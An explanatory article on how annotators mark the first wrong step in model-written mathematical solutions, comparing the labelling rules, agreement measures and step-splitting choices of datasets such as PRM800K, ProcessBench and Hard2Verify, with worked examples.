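# How reliably people find the first wrong step in a step-by-step mathematical solution

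## The task and what it is used for

First-error annotation means reading a step-by-step mathematical solution, usually written by a language model, and marking the first wrong step. Annotators range from paid workers without special training to people with doctoral-level mathematics. Developers treat the marks as correct when they train reward models on them, and benchmark builders do the same when they use such marks to test whether a model can find errors.

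*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the task in a form that several later papers adopt. The annotator receives a problem P and a solution in n steps, s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, and returns an index i. An index of 0 or more means that the earliest error is in step sᵢ, and −1 means that every step is correct. Counting starts from 0, so an index of 2 refers to the third step.

An answer earns credit only if it matches the key exactly, so answering step 4 when the key has step 3 scores the same as reporting no error. To keep a model from scoring well by always answering −1 (no error), ProcessBench reports F1 = 2ab / (a + b), the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy a on solutions with an error and its accuracy b on solutions without one. Always answering −1 gives a = 0 and b = 1, so F1 is 0.

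### A worked example

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) released PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels for the steps in model-written solutions to competition-style problems. One problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000, and the model's solution has 16 steps.

| Step | Content | Human rating | Status |
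|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | States the aim | 0 | Sound |
| 1 | Proposes to factor both numbers into primes | 0 | Sound |
| 2 | 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴ | −1 | False |
| 3–12 | Work out the prime factorisation of 20!, with 2¹⁸ and 5⁴ in it | none | True, and independent of step 2 |
| 13 | Take the lowest power of each common prime | none | True |
| 14 | The lowest powers of 2 and 5 are 9 and 4 | none | Carries the error forward |
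| 15 | 2⁹ × 5⁴ = 320,000 | none | Carries the error forward |

The first equality in step 2 is wrong, because 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000, not 200,000. The second equality holds. The correct factorisation of 200,000 is 2⁶ × 5⁵. Step 14 correctly picks the smaller of the exponents 18 and 9, but the 9 should have been a 6. The right answer is 2⁶ × 5⁴ = 40,000.

On PRM800K's scale, a rating of 0 marks a step that is acceptable but makes no progress, and −1 marks a wrong step. The annotator rated the first three steps 0, 0 and −1, and the task ended there, with index 2 as the first error. The task took 278 seconds, but that includes rating four alternative versions of step 2, one of which repeated the same false factorisation, so it doesn't show exactly how long the annotator took to find the error.

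The last line alone shows that the solution is wrong, because no factor of 200,000 can be larger than 200,000. A reader who checks only that line will not know where the error occurred.

### From one mark to a label on every step

A program can grade the final answer of this solution by comparing 320,000 with 40,000. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from such grades, while a process reward model (PRM) learns from judgements of the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained both kinds to predict "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. The ORM's target is the same after every step of a solution and depends on whether the final answer matches the reference. The PRM's target depends on whether all the steps so far are correct.

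Each label covers the solution "so far", so one mark is enough to label every step. The annotators marked only the first step with a major mistake. The researchers then labelled every earlier step correct, and labelled the marked step and everything after it incorrect. This gave them 9,856 step labels from 1,560 annotated solutions, a little over six per solution. In the 20! example, the rule gives two correct labels and fourteen incorrect ones, although eleven of the fourteen steps labelled incorrect are mathematically true. An "incorrect" label means that the solution has a major mistake at or before that step, not necessarily that the step itself is wrong.

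Lightman and colleagues instead left the steps after the first error without labels. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write out the usual training objective for this case. Let rₜ be the probability the model gives to step t being correct, given the problem and the solution up to that point. With steps counted from 0, the model's probability that the first error is at step i is

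r₀ × r₁ × … × rᵢ₋₁ × (1 − rᵢ),

and its probability that there is no error is r₀ × r₁ × … × rₙ₋₁. These n + 1 probabilities sum to 1, so the model chooses among the same answers as the annotator did, and training raises the probability of the annotator's choice. For the 20! solution that quantity is r₀ × r₁ × (1 − r₂), and steps 3 to 15 play no part. Had the annotator passed over step 2 and marked step 14, training would have pushed r₂ up, towards accepting the false factorisation.

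Some models called PRMs instead estimate the chance that a partial solution will eventually reach the right answer. Running many completions and checking their answers can produce labels for this without a human reader.

The reason to pay people to read solutions is that some reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which grading only the final answer misses. Uesato and colleagues give an example that correctly arrives at 12 face masks using the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". How often this happens depends heavily on the problems. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems from GSM8K and 51.8% of those for Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Those solutions were written by open models from 2024 and earlier, so the rates for current systems may well differ.

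Trained PRMs are most commonly used to choose among candidate solutions. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities to score each solution (the 20! solution received about 0.01) and picked the highest-scoring of 1,860 candidates for each of 500 test problems. The PRM's pick was right 78.2% of the time, against 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for taking the most frequent answer. The two reward models had learned from different data, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment on matched data, with labels from a large PRM instead of human annotators, and process labels again gave better results. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also describes using PRMs to steer a search while the solution is still being constructed and to supply step-by-step rewards in reinforcement learning. Teachers do the same task on pupils' work. For *Stepwise Verification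 and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024), experienced teachers picked the exact step with the error in student solutions and then classified the error, as material for building automated tutors.

Whether PRM training needs human marks is less settled than these results suggest. On grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues found that re-ranking with a PRM gave almost the same final-answer error rate (14.1%) as re-ranking with an ORM (14.8%). Their ORM's predictions even agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with the outcome labels it had trained on (77%), though they warn that this may be specific to the domain. Lightman and colleagues, who had far more step labels, attribute the difference from their own result to scale. More recently, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM with neither step labels nor final answers, and it located first errors up to 15 percentage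 points more accurately than a baseline that scored each solution separately with the same underlying model. In contrast, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that models trained with human or other large-scale step supervision were best at finding errors, and that one trained on pseudo-labels did very badly. Both papers measure success on ProcessBench, whose answer key comes from human marks, so even the work that trains without human marks needs them for evaluation.

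### The main label sets

The set that Uesato and colleagues published in 2022 covers grade-school word problems, and its annotators could consult a reference solution. PRM800K (2023) has labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the harder MATH collection. Models that OpenAI had fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote all of these solutions. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, which has 2,186 solutions to five rule-bound tasks such as word sorting and multistep arithmetic. People labelled the solutions for four of the tasks, and the labels for the fifth are mostly automatic. ProcessBench (2024) has 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from grade school to Olympiad level. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent Olympiad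 problems, and its annotators labelled all 1,860 steps.

Newer datasets also record the first wrong step. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), for example, three annotators each mark it in solutions to logical and scientific problems. Potato Annotator's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)* describes a default mode in which the annotator clicks the first incorrect step and the software marks every earlier step correct. The datasets define a wrong step differently, so two of them could label different steps as the first wrong one in the same solution.

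### Why annotators stop at the first error

Hard2Verify is unusual in asking annotators to judge every step. Elsewhere they stop at the first wrong step, partly because it is unclear whether the steps after it should count as correct. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues give the example of a step that computes x = 2 where x should be 3. The algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number. Tyen and colleagues had annotators skip the remaining steps for the same reason. In the 20! solution, an annotator who stops at step 2 does not have to decide whether step 14 is correct. A teacher who gives credit for errors carried forward would pass step 14, while Pandit and colleagues would fail it because they count any step derived from a mistake as incorrect.

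Lightman and colleagues argue that marking the first wrong step takes a person about as much work as judging the whole solution when there is no easily checked final answer, because judging the solution then amounts to finding its first mistake. This holds for correct solutions, which the reader must check to the end either way, but less well for wrong ones. Any error, or an impossible result like 320,000, is enough to show that a solution is wrong, whereas naming the *first* error also requires confirming that every earlier step is correct.

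An early phase of labelling, which supplied about 5% of PRM800K, gave another reason to stop at the first wrong step. In that phase, annotators continued past a wrong step from an acceptable alternative, which they could write themselves if the model offered none. The solutions often became long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress. In the second phase, the task ended at the first negative step.

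Lightman and colleagues also stopped labelling at the first wrong step to make the comparison between outcome and process supervision cleaner. For a correct solution, outcome and process labels give the same information. For a wrong one, both show that there is a mistake, but the process label also shows where it is. Labels on later steps would have given the PRM a further advantage, making the comparison harder to interpret. This reason for stopping doesn't apply when the goal is simply to train the best PRM.

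When Zheng and colleagues looked for earlier test material to compare with ProcessBench, they could count only 90 complete solutions in PRM800K, because the solutions in its second-phase test set break off at the first error. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, raise a deeper objection to stopping at the first error. Models that reason at length often make a mistake, notice it and recover, so correct steps can follow wrong ones. They tested three open PRMs on solutions with right final answers, some free of errors and some with an error that was later repaired. Between the error-free and the repaired solutions, the share accepted as correct fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for the best PRM, from 0.93 to 0.59 for another, and from 0.79 to 0.27 for Math-Shepherd. Math-Shepherd was trained on automatic labels, so human annotators stopping early cannot explain its drop, but the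 results still show a clear mismatch with self-correcting solutions.

Their remedy is to label every step under two rules. A step that builds on an earlier error is wrong, and a step that repairs the error or starts a sound new approach is right. These rules still don't cover some steps. For example, steps 3 to 12 of the 20! solution follow the original plan and neither build on the false factorisation nor repair it.

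### Agreement, accuracy, detection and location

Papers on this task report several figures as evidence that labels are good, but the figures measure different things. Agreement is how often two annotators give the same answer for the same solution. Uesato and colleagues put it at 92% for the first wrong step, after removing the least consistent annotators. High agreement does not rule out shared mistakes. For example, if two annotators both miss the error in 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ and mark step 14 instead, they agree but are both wrong.

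Measuring accuracy requires knowing where the error is independently of the annotators being tested. In the 20! solution, arithmetic shows where it is. More often, researchers use their own gold labels. Uesato and colleagues screened candidate annotators on solutions where three authors had unanimously picked the same first major mistake. This is a sensible standard, but it still depends on human judgement. They also print a solution that they would have marked correct but an annotator marked wrong because of a blank step before the final answer. *MathDebugger* (2025) excluded the work of annotators whose "consensus-adjudicated accuracy" fell below 90%. Despite its name, that figure measures agreement with a settled group verdict, so it would not reveal an error that the whole group had missed.

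In detection, the annotator decides only whether the solution contains a wrong step, while location also requires identifying the first one. Anyone who locates an error has also detected it, so on a given set of answers location accuracy can never exceed detection accuracy. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 scored 89.7 for detection and 70.6 for location, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.7 and 52.5. Each score is the average of the accuracies on flawed and on correct solutions. Part of the gap between detection and location may come from the prompts, since Pandit and colleagues derived the detection verdict from step-by-step judgements but asked for the location directly as one number.

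Human checks also need to separate detecting an error from locating the first one. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a human inspector confirmed that all 180 solutions flagged by a GPT-5.6 model contained a wrong step. Whether the model had pointed to the first wrong step was a separate judgement, which required the inspector to read all the steps before it. The two tasks also differ in how often guessing succeeds. A coin toss gets detection right half the time, while a random answer on a 16-step solution names the right index one time in seventeen.

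## Deciding what counts as the first error

Some steps are the first error under any definition. Zheng and colleagues print a ProcessBench problem in which the task is to find the whole number n from 0 to 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° in step 1, then claims in step 2 that cos 208° = cos(180° − 208°). This is false, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ, and the answer key gives index 2 as the first error. The definition matters when a step is true but unhelpful or hard to check, when the solution leaves something out, or when a later step corrects a mistake.

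| Rule | A step is wrong if |
|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | it gives incorrect information, or a solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution |
| Lightman and colleagues, for PRM800K | it is incorrect, unreasonable, out of place or hard to check |
| Zheng and colleagues, for ProcessBench | it has a mathematical, logical, conceptual or completeness error, or the annotator's own expertise says it is wrong |
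| Pandit and colleagues, for Hard2Verify | it is false, does not follow from earlier correct steps, lacks justification, or rests on an earlier wrong step |

The last condition for Hard2Verify changes the labels on later steps but never the position of the first error, because a step can only inherit a mistake from an earlier step. Each of the other differences between the rules can change which step counts as the first error.

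ProcessBench describes four types of error. Mathematical errors are wrong calculations, slips in algebra or misused formulas. Logical errors include invalid deductions and unwarranted assumptions, while conceptual errors come from misunderstanding a concept or the problem itself. Completeness errors leave out a condition, constraint or justification that the solution needs to be valid. Zheng and colleagues offered these as typical cases and encouraged annotators to use their own judgement beyond them, which leaves room for mathematicians' differing standards of proof. They did not ask annotators to record the type of each error because they thought classifying errors this way was intractable, so readers cannot look up how many of the first errors in ProcessBench are omissions and how many are false statements.

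### True statements in wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first "major mistake", which they defined to include any incorrect information, so even small slips count. In one of their examples, a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet rowed. Step 5 of the solution divides 2 by 10 but gives the result, 0.2 litres, as the amount for every ten feet instead of every foot. The annotator marked this step. Step 6 repeats the 0.2 with another wrong unit, and step 7 calculates 80 × 0.2 as 1.6 instead of 16. A reader who ignored unit errors would have chosen step 7.

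A true equation can also be a wrong step. In another of their examples, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. Step 0 sets up 120 − 20 − 15 − 12 − 18, and step 1 continues with 120 − 55 = 65. That equation is true, but it doesn't follow from step 0, because the four sales add up to 65, not 55. The annotator marked step 1 as the error.

The second half of the definition, about steps that a solver would have to undo, can apply to a step that contains nothing false. One problem describes a bird that flies 300 miles south, 36 miles north and 110 miles south, and asks for the distance between her northern and southern homes. The solution adds the three figures to get the total she travels from one home to the other, 446 miles, and then gives 446 as the answer. She does travel 446 miles, but the homes are only 374 miles apart. An annotator looking for the first false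 statement would mark the answer line, while one who thinks a solver would have to undo the addition would mark the step before it. But a solver could also ignore the total and work out 300 − 36 + 110, so the definition doesn't determine which step is the first error. Uesato and colleagues print this solution without a step label.

PRM800K's ratings cover usefulness and clarity as well as correctness. According to the labelling instructions that Lightman and colleagues summarise, a neutral step must be correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any calculations in it must be easy to verify. A positive step must also make progress. Every other step is rated negative.

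The full instructions for the second phase of labelling gave annotators about 30 seconds to verify a step, or longer if they were rusty in that area of mathematics. They could use a calculator for simple sums and look up a theorem with a quick web search. If they felt they needed pencil and paper, they had to rate the step negative for poor explanation, even if it was true. They also had to give negative ratings to off-topic remarks, references to a missing diagram, and suggestions that led straight to an obvious dead end.

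For example, suppose a solution states the true identity x⁴ + 4 = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2) without any working. An annotator who can expand the brackets mentally would accept the step, while one who needs to write out the expansion would rate it −1. The position of the first error would then depend on the annotator as well as the solution. Under the rule of Uesato and colleagues, both annotators should accept the step.

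Repetition can have a similar effect. The PRM800K instructions give the example of finding the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, where the solution lists 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4, 2³ = 8 and so on. Annotators should rate the early lines positive, then switch to neutral somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, because further lines delay the observation that the last digits repeat. They should also give a negative rating to a step that leads into a repetitive pattern when the pattern obviously ought to stop. A long enough list could therefore have its first "error" at a true line such as 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

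A rating of −1 in PRM800K doesn't necessarily mean that a step is false. The released data contain the rating but not the reason for it, so a researcher who wants only the false steps would have to reread those rated −1.

The neutral rating can also be interpreted in more than one way. Lightman and colleagues' main text uses it for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading statement or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. Their appendix uses it for sound steps that make no progress. They point out that researchers can decide later whether to count neutral steps as positive or negative, but that choice can change which step counts as the first error. In the 20! solution, where the first two steps are rated 0 (neutral), counting neutral as negative would move the first error from step 2 to step 0.

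For proofs, Pandit and colleagues require the annotator to check that the conditions of any theorem used hold and that the solution states and applies the theorem correctly. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about polynomials after proving it for a single input. The annotator rejected the step because two expressions that are equal at one point need not have the same coefficients. This objection is to the reasoning, so it would hold even if the claim were true.

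PRM800K is stricter than Hard2Verify about skipped arguments, though. When a solution says that a second case follows "by a similar argument", Hard2Verify annotators must work out whether the earlier argument carries over, and they accept the step if it does. A PRM800K annotator should reject the same step if that check takes pencil and paper. Hard2Verify is stricter about small mistakes. Pandit and colleagues asked annotators to document every error, "no matter how minor", whereas the PRM800K instructions advise annotators to focus on substance instead of nitpicks.

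These differences matter when researchers train a model under one rule and test it under another. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a PRM on PRM800K and tested it on ProcessBench, so it may have learned to reject some true steps that the ProcessBench annotators would accept. Despite the mismatch, it did better than the other open PRMs in their tests. None of these papers reports labelling the same solutions under two of the rules, which would show how often the choice of rule changes the first error.

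### Where to put a missing case

An omission is harder to locate than a false statement, because the missing words are not in any step. The PRM800K instructions illustrate this with the equation x² + x = 0, whose solutions are x = 0 and x = −1. Solution A below follows their example, and solution B is the same except that step 1 leaves out the condition.

| Step | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
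| 0 | The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0 | The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0 |
| 1 | If x is not 0, divide by x to get x + 1 = 0 | Divide by x to get x + 1 = 0 |
| 2 | Answer: x = −1 | Answer: x = −1 |
| First error | Step 2 | Step 1 |

Under the instructions, the error in solution A is at the answer line. Step 1 gets a positive rating because it is true, or perhaps a neutral one because it leaves the reader wondering about x = 0. The answer line gets a negative rating because the solution ends without considering that case.

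The other rules lead to the same step for different reasons. Under the rule of Uesato and colleagues, step 1 is acceptable because it is true and a solver could go on to handle x = 0 without undoing it. The answer is incorrect because it omits a root. Under Pandit and colleagues' explicit convention, the annotator marks the last step if the solution as a whole misses a case. In ProcessBench the omission would be a completeness error, but the definition doesn't specify which step to mark for such an error. Step 2 is the natural choice, though an annotator could argue for step 1, where the solution raises two possibilities and pursues only one.

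In solution B, the error moves one step earlier under all four rules. Step 1 now divides by a quantity that may be zero, which loses the root x = 0. Uesato and colleagues' rule makes this a major mistake, because a solver would have to undo the division to recover the root. A PRM800K annotator would mark the step wrong. Under the ProcessBench rule it makes an unwarranted assumption, and under the Hard2Verify rule it uses an operation without meeting its conditions. The answer line now carries the error forward.

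An automatic check of the final answer would give the same result for A and B. An annotator has to notice a short condition in step 1 to tell them apart, and anyone who misses it could easily give A the index that is correct for B.

It makes sense to wait until the end of a solution before marking a missing case, because a later step may still supply it. The PRM800K instructions illustrate this with a version of the problem that asks for a proof that the roots are integers. An annotator should reject a proof that is presented as complete after considering only x = −1. If the proof adds that the remaining root, x = 0, is also an integer, every step is acceptable.

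An intermediate result does not get the same allowance, because the solution has already presented it as established. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a proof splits a claim about all real numbers into positive and negative cases, but proves the positive case only for whole numbers. Under their guidelines, the annotator should mark the step that concludes the positive case, along with any later steps that depend on it. The example also leaves out zero, which the guidelines do not mention. Under their convention, the annotator would mark that gap at the last step of the proof.

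Claude Sonnet 4 made a comparable omission in a solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. In one step, it wrote a number as a whole number m plus a fraction and considered only a case in which m was odd. The annotators judged the step incomplete because it ignored a branch with m even. They also objected that the step invoked a theorem without specifying the estimate it needed.

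These conventions make omissions easier to label consistently, but the index may no longer match the place where the solution needs repair. In solution A, the missing case belongs after step 1, but the error is marked at step 2. A PRM trained on this label has to detect from the answer line that something earlier is missing. It also learns to accept step 1, which is correct because the step is true.

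Annotators who do not share a convention can notice the same gap and report different steps. Models tested on Hard2Verify face the same difficulty. The prompt for locating the first error describes an incorrect step as one that contains a mathematical error or logical inconsistency, or rests on an earlier error. It omits the annotators' convention for missing cases and their detailed instructions on checking theorems. A model could notice a missing case, report the step where the solution splits into cases, and be marked wrong because the answer key lists the last step. Some location errors on Hard2Verify may therefore reflect an unstated convention, but the published scores do not separate these from real failures to find the mistake.

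### When a later step repairs the mistake

A correction does not change which step was wrong first, but it affects what readers can infer from the index about the rest of the solution. Suppose the solver in solution B continues past x = −1, notices the lost root and goes back for it. The table shows how three sets of rules apply to this longer version.

| Step | Content | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues, second phase | Yang and colleagues |
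|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0 | correct | positive | correct |
| 1 | Divide by x to get x + 1 = 0 | incorrect | negative | incorrect |
| 2 | So x = −1 | incorrect | no label | incorrect |
| 3 | Dividing by x lost a root, so return to x(x + 1) = 0, which gives x = 0 or x = −1 | incorrect | no label | correct |
| 4 | Answer: x = 0 and x = −1 | incorrect | no label | correct |

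The first error is at step 1 in every column. Uesato and colleagues' labels cover the whole solution so far, so even the correct final answer counts as "incorrect". Under the Hard2Verify guidelines, step 3 should pass because it returns to the sound equation in step 0 and doesn't depend on the faulty division. The guidelines have no separate rule for corrections. They probably need one less often than most guidelines do, because Pandit and colleagues asked the models for finished, exam-style proofs.

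Under the PRM800K instructions, annotators could give a positive rating to a step that pointed out an earlier mistake nobody had noticed. They could also give one to a reasonable approach that eventually failed, because the goal was to teach models to recover from unsuccessful attempts. But second-phase labelling stopped at the first negative step, so annotators would normally reach a correction only if they had missed the mistake it corrected.

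A step such as "Let's try factoring" may also lead nowhere without being false. Under the PRM800K instructions, such a step is acceptable if a sensible person might try it and the dead end is not immediately obvious. Under the rule of Uesato and colleagues, an annotator could mark the same step as an error if the solver later had to undo it. For solutions that explore several approaches, the two rules could place the first error many steps apart.

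Yang and colleagues propose two rules for labeling later steps, error propagation and error cessation. Both assume that an error has already occurred, so the first error needs a separate definition. In the table above, step 2 is incorrect under propagation because it builds on the faulty division, and step 3 is correct under cessation because it repairs the mistake. The rules also require more than one mark per solution, since a first-error index of 1 does not show where the labels return to "correct".

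*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems that use tools such as search engines. It rates each step +1 if it helps, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, every step that depends on it is also rated −1 until the system corrects the mistake or begins an independent subtask.

Annotators still have to check whether an apparent correction is real. Yang and colleagues print a geometry solution in which a point C lies on a 120° arc between A and B. The solution first gives the angle ACB as 60°, then continues with "Wait, no" and some reconsideration, but returns to 60° a few sentences later. The angle is actually 120°, because an inscribed angle is half the arc opposite it, and the arc opposite C is the remaining 240°. The first error is therefore the original claim of 60°, since the solution never corrects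 it.

Yang and colleagues used a reasoning model to apply their rules at scale, and people with bachelor's or graduate degrees checked how well different models applied them. The checkers accepted 96.3% of the step judgements by OpenAI's o1, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. They accepted a judgement only if both the model's verdict and its explanation seemed reasonable. Because the checkers could see both while checking, these percentages don't measure how often they would have reached the same judgements unaided.

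To find out whether labels after the first error were useful, Yang and colleagues trained three PRMs. The first learned from the labels on every step. The second used the same solutions but only the labels up to the first error. The third also used only labels up to the first error, but was given additional solutions to match the first PRM's number of labels. Each PRM then chose the best of 64 candidate solutions to each test problem.

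| Training labels | Correct on 500 MATH problems | Correct on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 79.2% | 23.3% |
| Up to the first error, same solutions | 78.0% | 20.0% |
| Up to the first error, additional solutions | 79.2% | 16.7% |

The AIME, a US competition, has only 30 problems a year across its two exams, so the differences on it amount to one or two problems. On the MATH problems, additional solutions made up for the missing later labels. With 16 or 32 candidates instead of 64, the PRM with additional solutions did slightly better than the one trained on labels for every step. Labelling past the first error got more training data out of each solution, but the experiment is only weak evidence that a PRM learns something from those later labels that it could not learn from more first-error labels.

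## Dividing a solution into steps

An annotator answers with a step number, so the possible answers depend on how the solution is divided. In the 20! solution from PRM800K, the false factorisation of 200,000 has index 2 because the model wrote two introductory lines before it. The same mistake would have had index 1 if the model had put its introduction on one line, and index 0 if it had put the introduction and the factorisation in one paragraph. The ten lines that factorise 20! come after the mistake, so their number doesn't affect the index.

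Researchers either get the model to write its solution in steps or divide the text once it is finished.

### Solutions that models write in steps

The simplest rule is one step per line. Uesato and colleagues used it for their grade-school solutions, with the final answer as the last line. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues trained the model that wrote the solutions to follow the same rule. They prompted it with a few examples to solve problems from the MATH training set, then fine-tuned it for one pass through the solutions that reached the right answer, to teach it the format rather than new mathematics. The model still determined how much went on each line.

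For BIG-Bench Mistake, Tyen and colleagues generated one step at a time. The model wrote until it produced a line break, the software stopped it there, and the model then wrote the next line with the earlier ones in view. This guarantees that each step is a single line, but a line can hold more than one claim. In one solution, the model has to put the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. Its fourth step correctly places "phone" before "ponderosa", then gives the order so far as "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa", leaving out "hypochlorite". The label marks the whole step as the first mistake, although half of it is right. (The next step lists all four words in the correct order, so the final answer is right too.)

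The average number of lines ranged from 5.0 for multistep arithmetic to 24.5 for Dyck languages, a bracket-matching task. In that task, the labelling program had to allow for solutions that merged the last two steps into one.

Pandit and colleagues could not retrain the commercial models they used, so they instructed the models in the prompt to enclose each step in a pair of tags. Some responses still consisted of a few long, dense steps, and the researchers removed these along with degenerate outputs and other unsuitable responses. Three models had each answered 80 problems, and the filtering reduced the 240 responses to 200. It removed a smaller share of the responses from Claude Sonnet 4 (8 of 80) than from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro combined (32 of 160).

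The 200 remaining responses average 9.3 steps. Removing the dense responses spared the annotators some awkward decisions about where an error begins, but it also means that Hard2Verify's labels cover only proofs that were already in manageable pieces. People may well do worse on the kind of proofs that were removed.

### Dividing text after it is written

The solutions in ProcessBench vary in layout because different models wrote them. The usual way to divide such text is at blank lines. For example, *ConfSpec* (2026), a method for making reasoning models faster, defines a step as the text up to the next blank line and treats each step as a coherent logical unit. This definition is meant to match how reasoning models format their output.

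Zheng and colleagues found that blank lines did not reliably mark logically complete steps in the solutions they collected. Some solutions had so many blank lines that the steps were short and logically incomplete, while others had so few that a single paragraph contained several parts of the argument. The researchers worried that annotators could not apply a common standard to steps of such different sizes.

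They therefore removed every line break from the solutions and asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert new paragraph breaks without changing the content. They show one solution, about the foci of an ellipse, before and after this process. In the original, displayed formulas are on separate lines, and one line contains only the symbol that closes a formula. In the new version, the formulas are within the paragraphs. The model also replaced the dollar signs around the mathematics with a different delimiter, which doesn't affect the argument.

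The reformatting model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the researchers discarded any whose final answer had changed. This check would not have caught a change to the working that kept the same final answer. Such a change should not make the labels wrong, because the annotators judged the reformatted text. But a mistake in an altered solution could have come from the model that reformatted it rather than the model that wrote it.

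Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the resulting text, called a trace, is harder to divide into steps. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues built DeltaBench from 1,236 traces, 562 of them on mathematics, by models including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview. The average trace in DeltaBench has 4,418 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest has 13,246. Cutting at blank lines gives a very large number of steps, many of which contribute little.

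He et al. kept the steps separated by blank lines but grouped them into sections. GPT-4 picked the first and last step of each section so that it covered one subtask, then wrote a short summary of the section. The traces have 16 sections on average, ranging from 2 to 53. Dividing the average trace length by the average number of sections gives about 280 tokens per section, roughly a long paragraph. Annotators judged each section for correctness and usefulness. If they found an error, they also recorded the number of the step where it first appeared, explained the error and wrote a correction.

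This keeps two levels of detail, so a researcher can check separately whether two annotators picked the same section and whether they picked the same step within it. But GPT-4's choice of boundaries now affects the labels. If it puts a definition in one section and the misuse of that definition in the next, annotators who notice the same problem could still disagree about the section. He and colleagues say that sections make annotation easier and are closer to how people think, which is plausible for a trace of several thousand words.

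### Cutting where the model is unsure

Layout need not decide the boundaries at all. In *AdaptiveStep* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues place them where the model that wrote the solution was least sure what to write next. For each token, they take the probability that the model gave to it, based on the problem and everything written so far:

cᵢ = p(tokenᵢ | problem, token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

They collect these values over many sampled solutions and choose a threshold that 2% of the tokens fall below. Each of those tokens becomes a boundary, so there is one boundary for every 50 tokens on average. The 2% figure comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's claim about the share of human thinking that is deep, which seems a weak basis for dividing a model's mathematical solutions into steps.

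The boundaries fall in very different places from line breaks. Models are especially confident when they start a new line, so Liu and colleagues found few boundaries there. Confidence tends to be low inside a mathematical expression, at the choice of a noun, or just before the final answer. In Liu and colleagues' toy example, 3 × (1 + 1), the model's confidence is low when it writes the value of 1 + 1, so a boundary would fall in the middle of the calculation.

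That is acceptable for their purpose because no person reads the steps. Their labels are automatic, and a step counts as correct if at least one of eight completions from that point reaches the right answer. A program can run this check from any point in the text, even after "3 ×", where a person would have no complete claim to assess.

*Believe Your Model* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in a system that checks a model's confidence while it reasons. The researchers tried cutting at high-entropy tokens, where the model's probability is spread over several continuations. This made the steps far too short, so they added a minimum length of 200. They still preferred to cut at blank lines because this keeps each paragraph's logic intact.

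### What granularity does to the label

Coarser steps locate the error less precisely. In the word-sorting example, the labeled step contains both a true comparison and a faulty list, and a model trained on that label has to infer which one was the problem. If the whole solution is a single step, the only possible answers are 0 and −1, so locating the error is the same as detecting it.

Coarse steps also make annotators appear more reliable. Suppose step k of a solution states x + 1/x ≥ 2, which is true only for x > 0, and step k + 1 applies it to x = −3, where the sum is −10/3. An annotator who reads step k as a claim about every x will mark step k. Another may recognise a standard inequality for positive numbers, assume the condition was understood, and mark step k + 1. Both have found the same mistake, and they would have marked the same step if the two steps had been combined.

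Suppose two annotators label 100 flawed solutions. They both name the right step on 80 of them. On the other 20 they split between k and k + 1 in this way, and the answer key gives step k. The table shows what happens if the researchers merge the two steps in those 20 solutions.

| Out of 100 solutions | Separate steps | Merged steps |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree with each other | 80 | 100 |
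| Annotator who chose k matches the key | 100 | 100 |
| Annotator who chose k + 1 matches the key | 80 | 100 |

Agreement rises from 80% to 100%, even though neither annotator has become better at finding errors. Correcting for chance would not reveal this, because perfect agreement gets the top score on any chance-corrected measure.

Merging steps can never lower agreement. Two marks on the same step stay together, and marks on neighbouring steps may end up on the same one. So when one label set has higher reported agreement than another, larger steps may explain part of the difference. It would help to know how far apart the disagreeing marks were, but ProcessBench's agreement figures, like its scores, count only exact matches and so do not show this.

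This argument relies on relabeling the marks annotators already made. People who read the merged version from the start might notice different things, which could raise or lower agreement.

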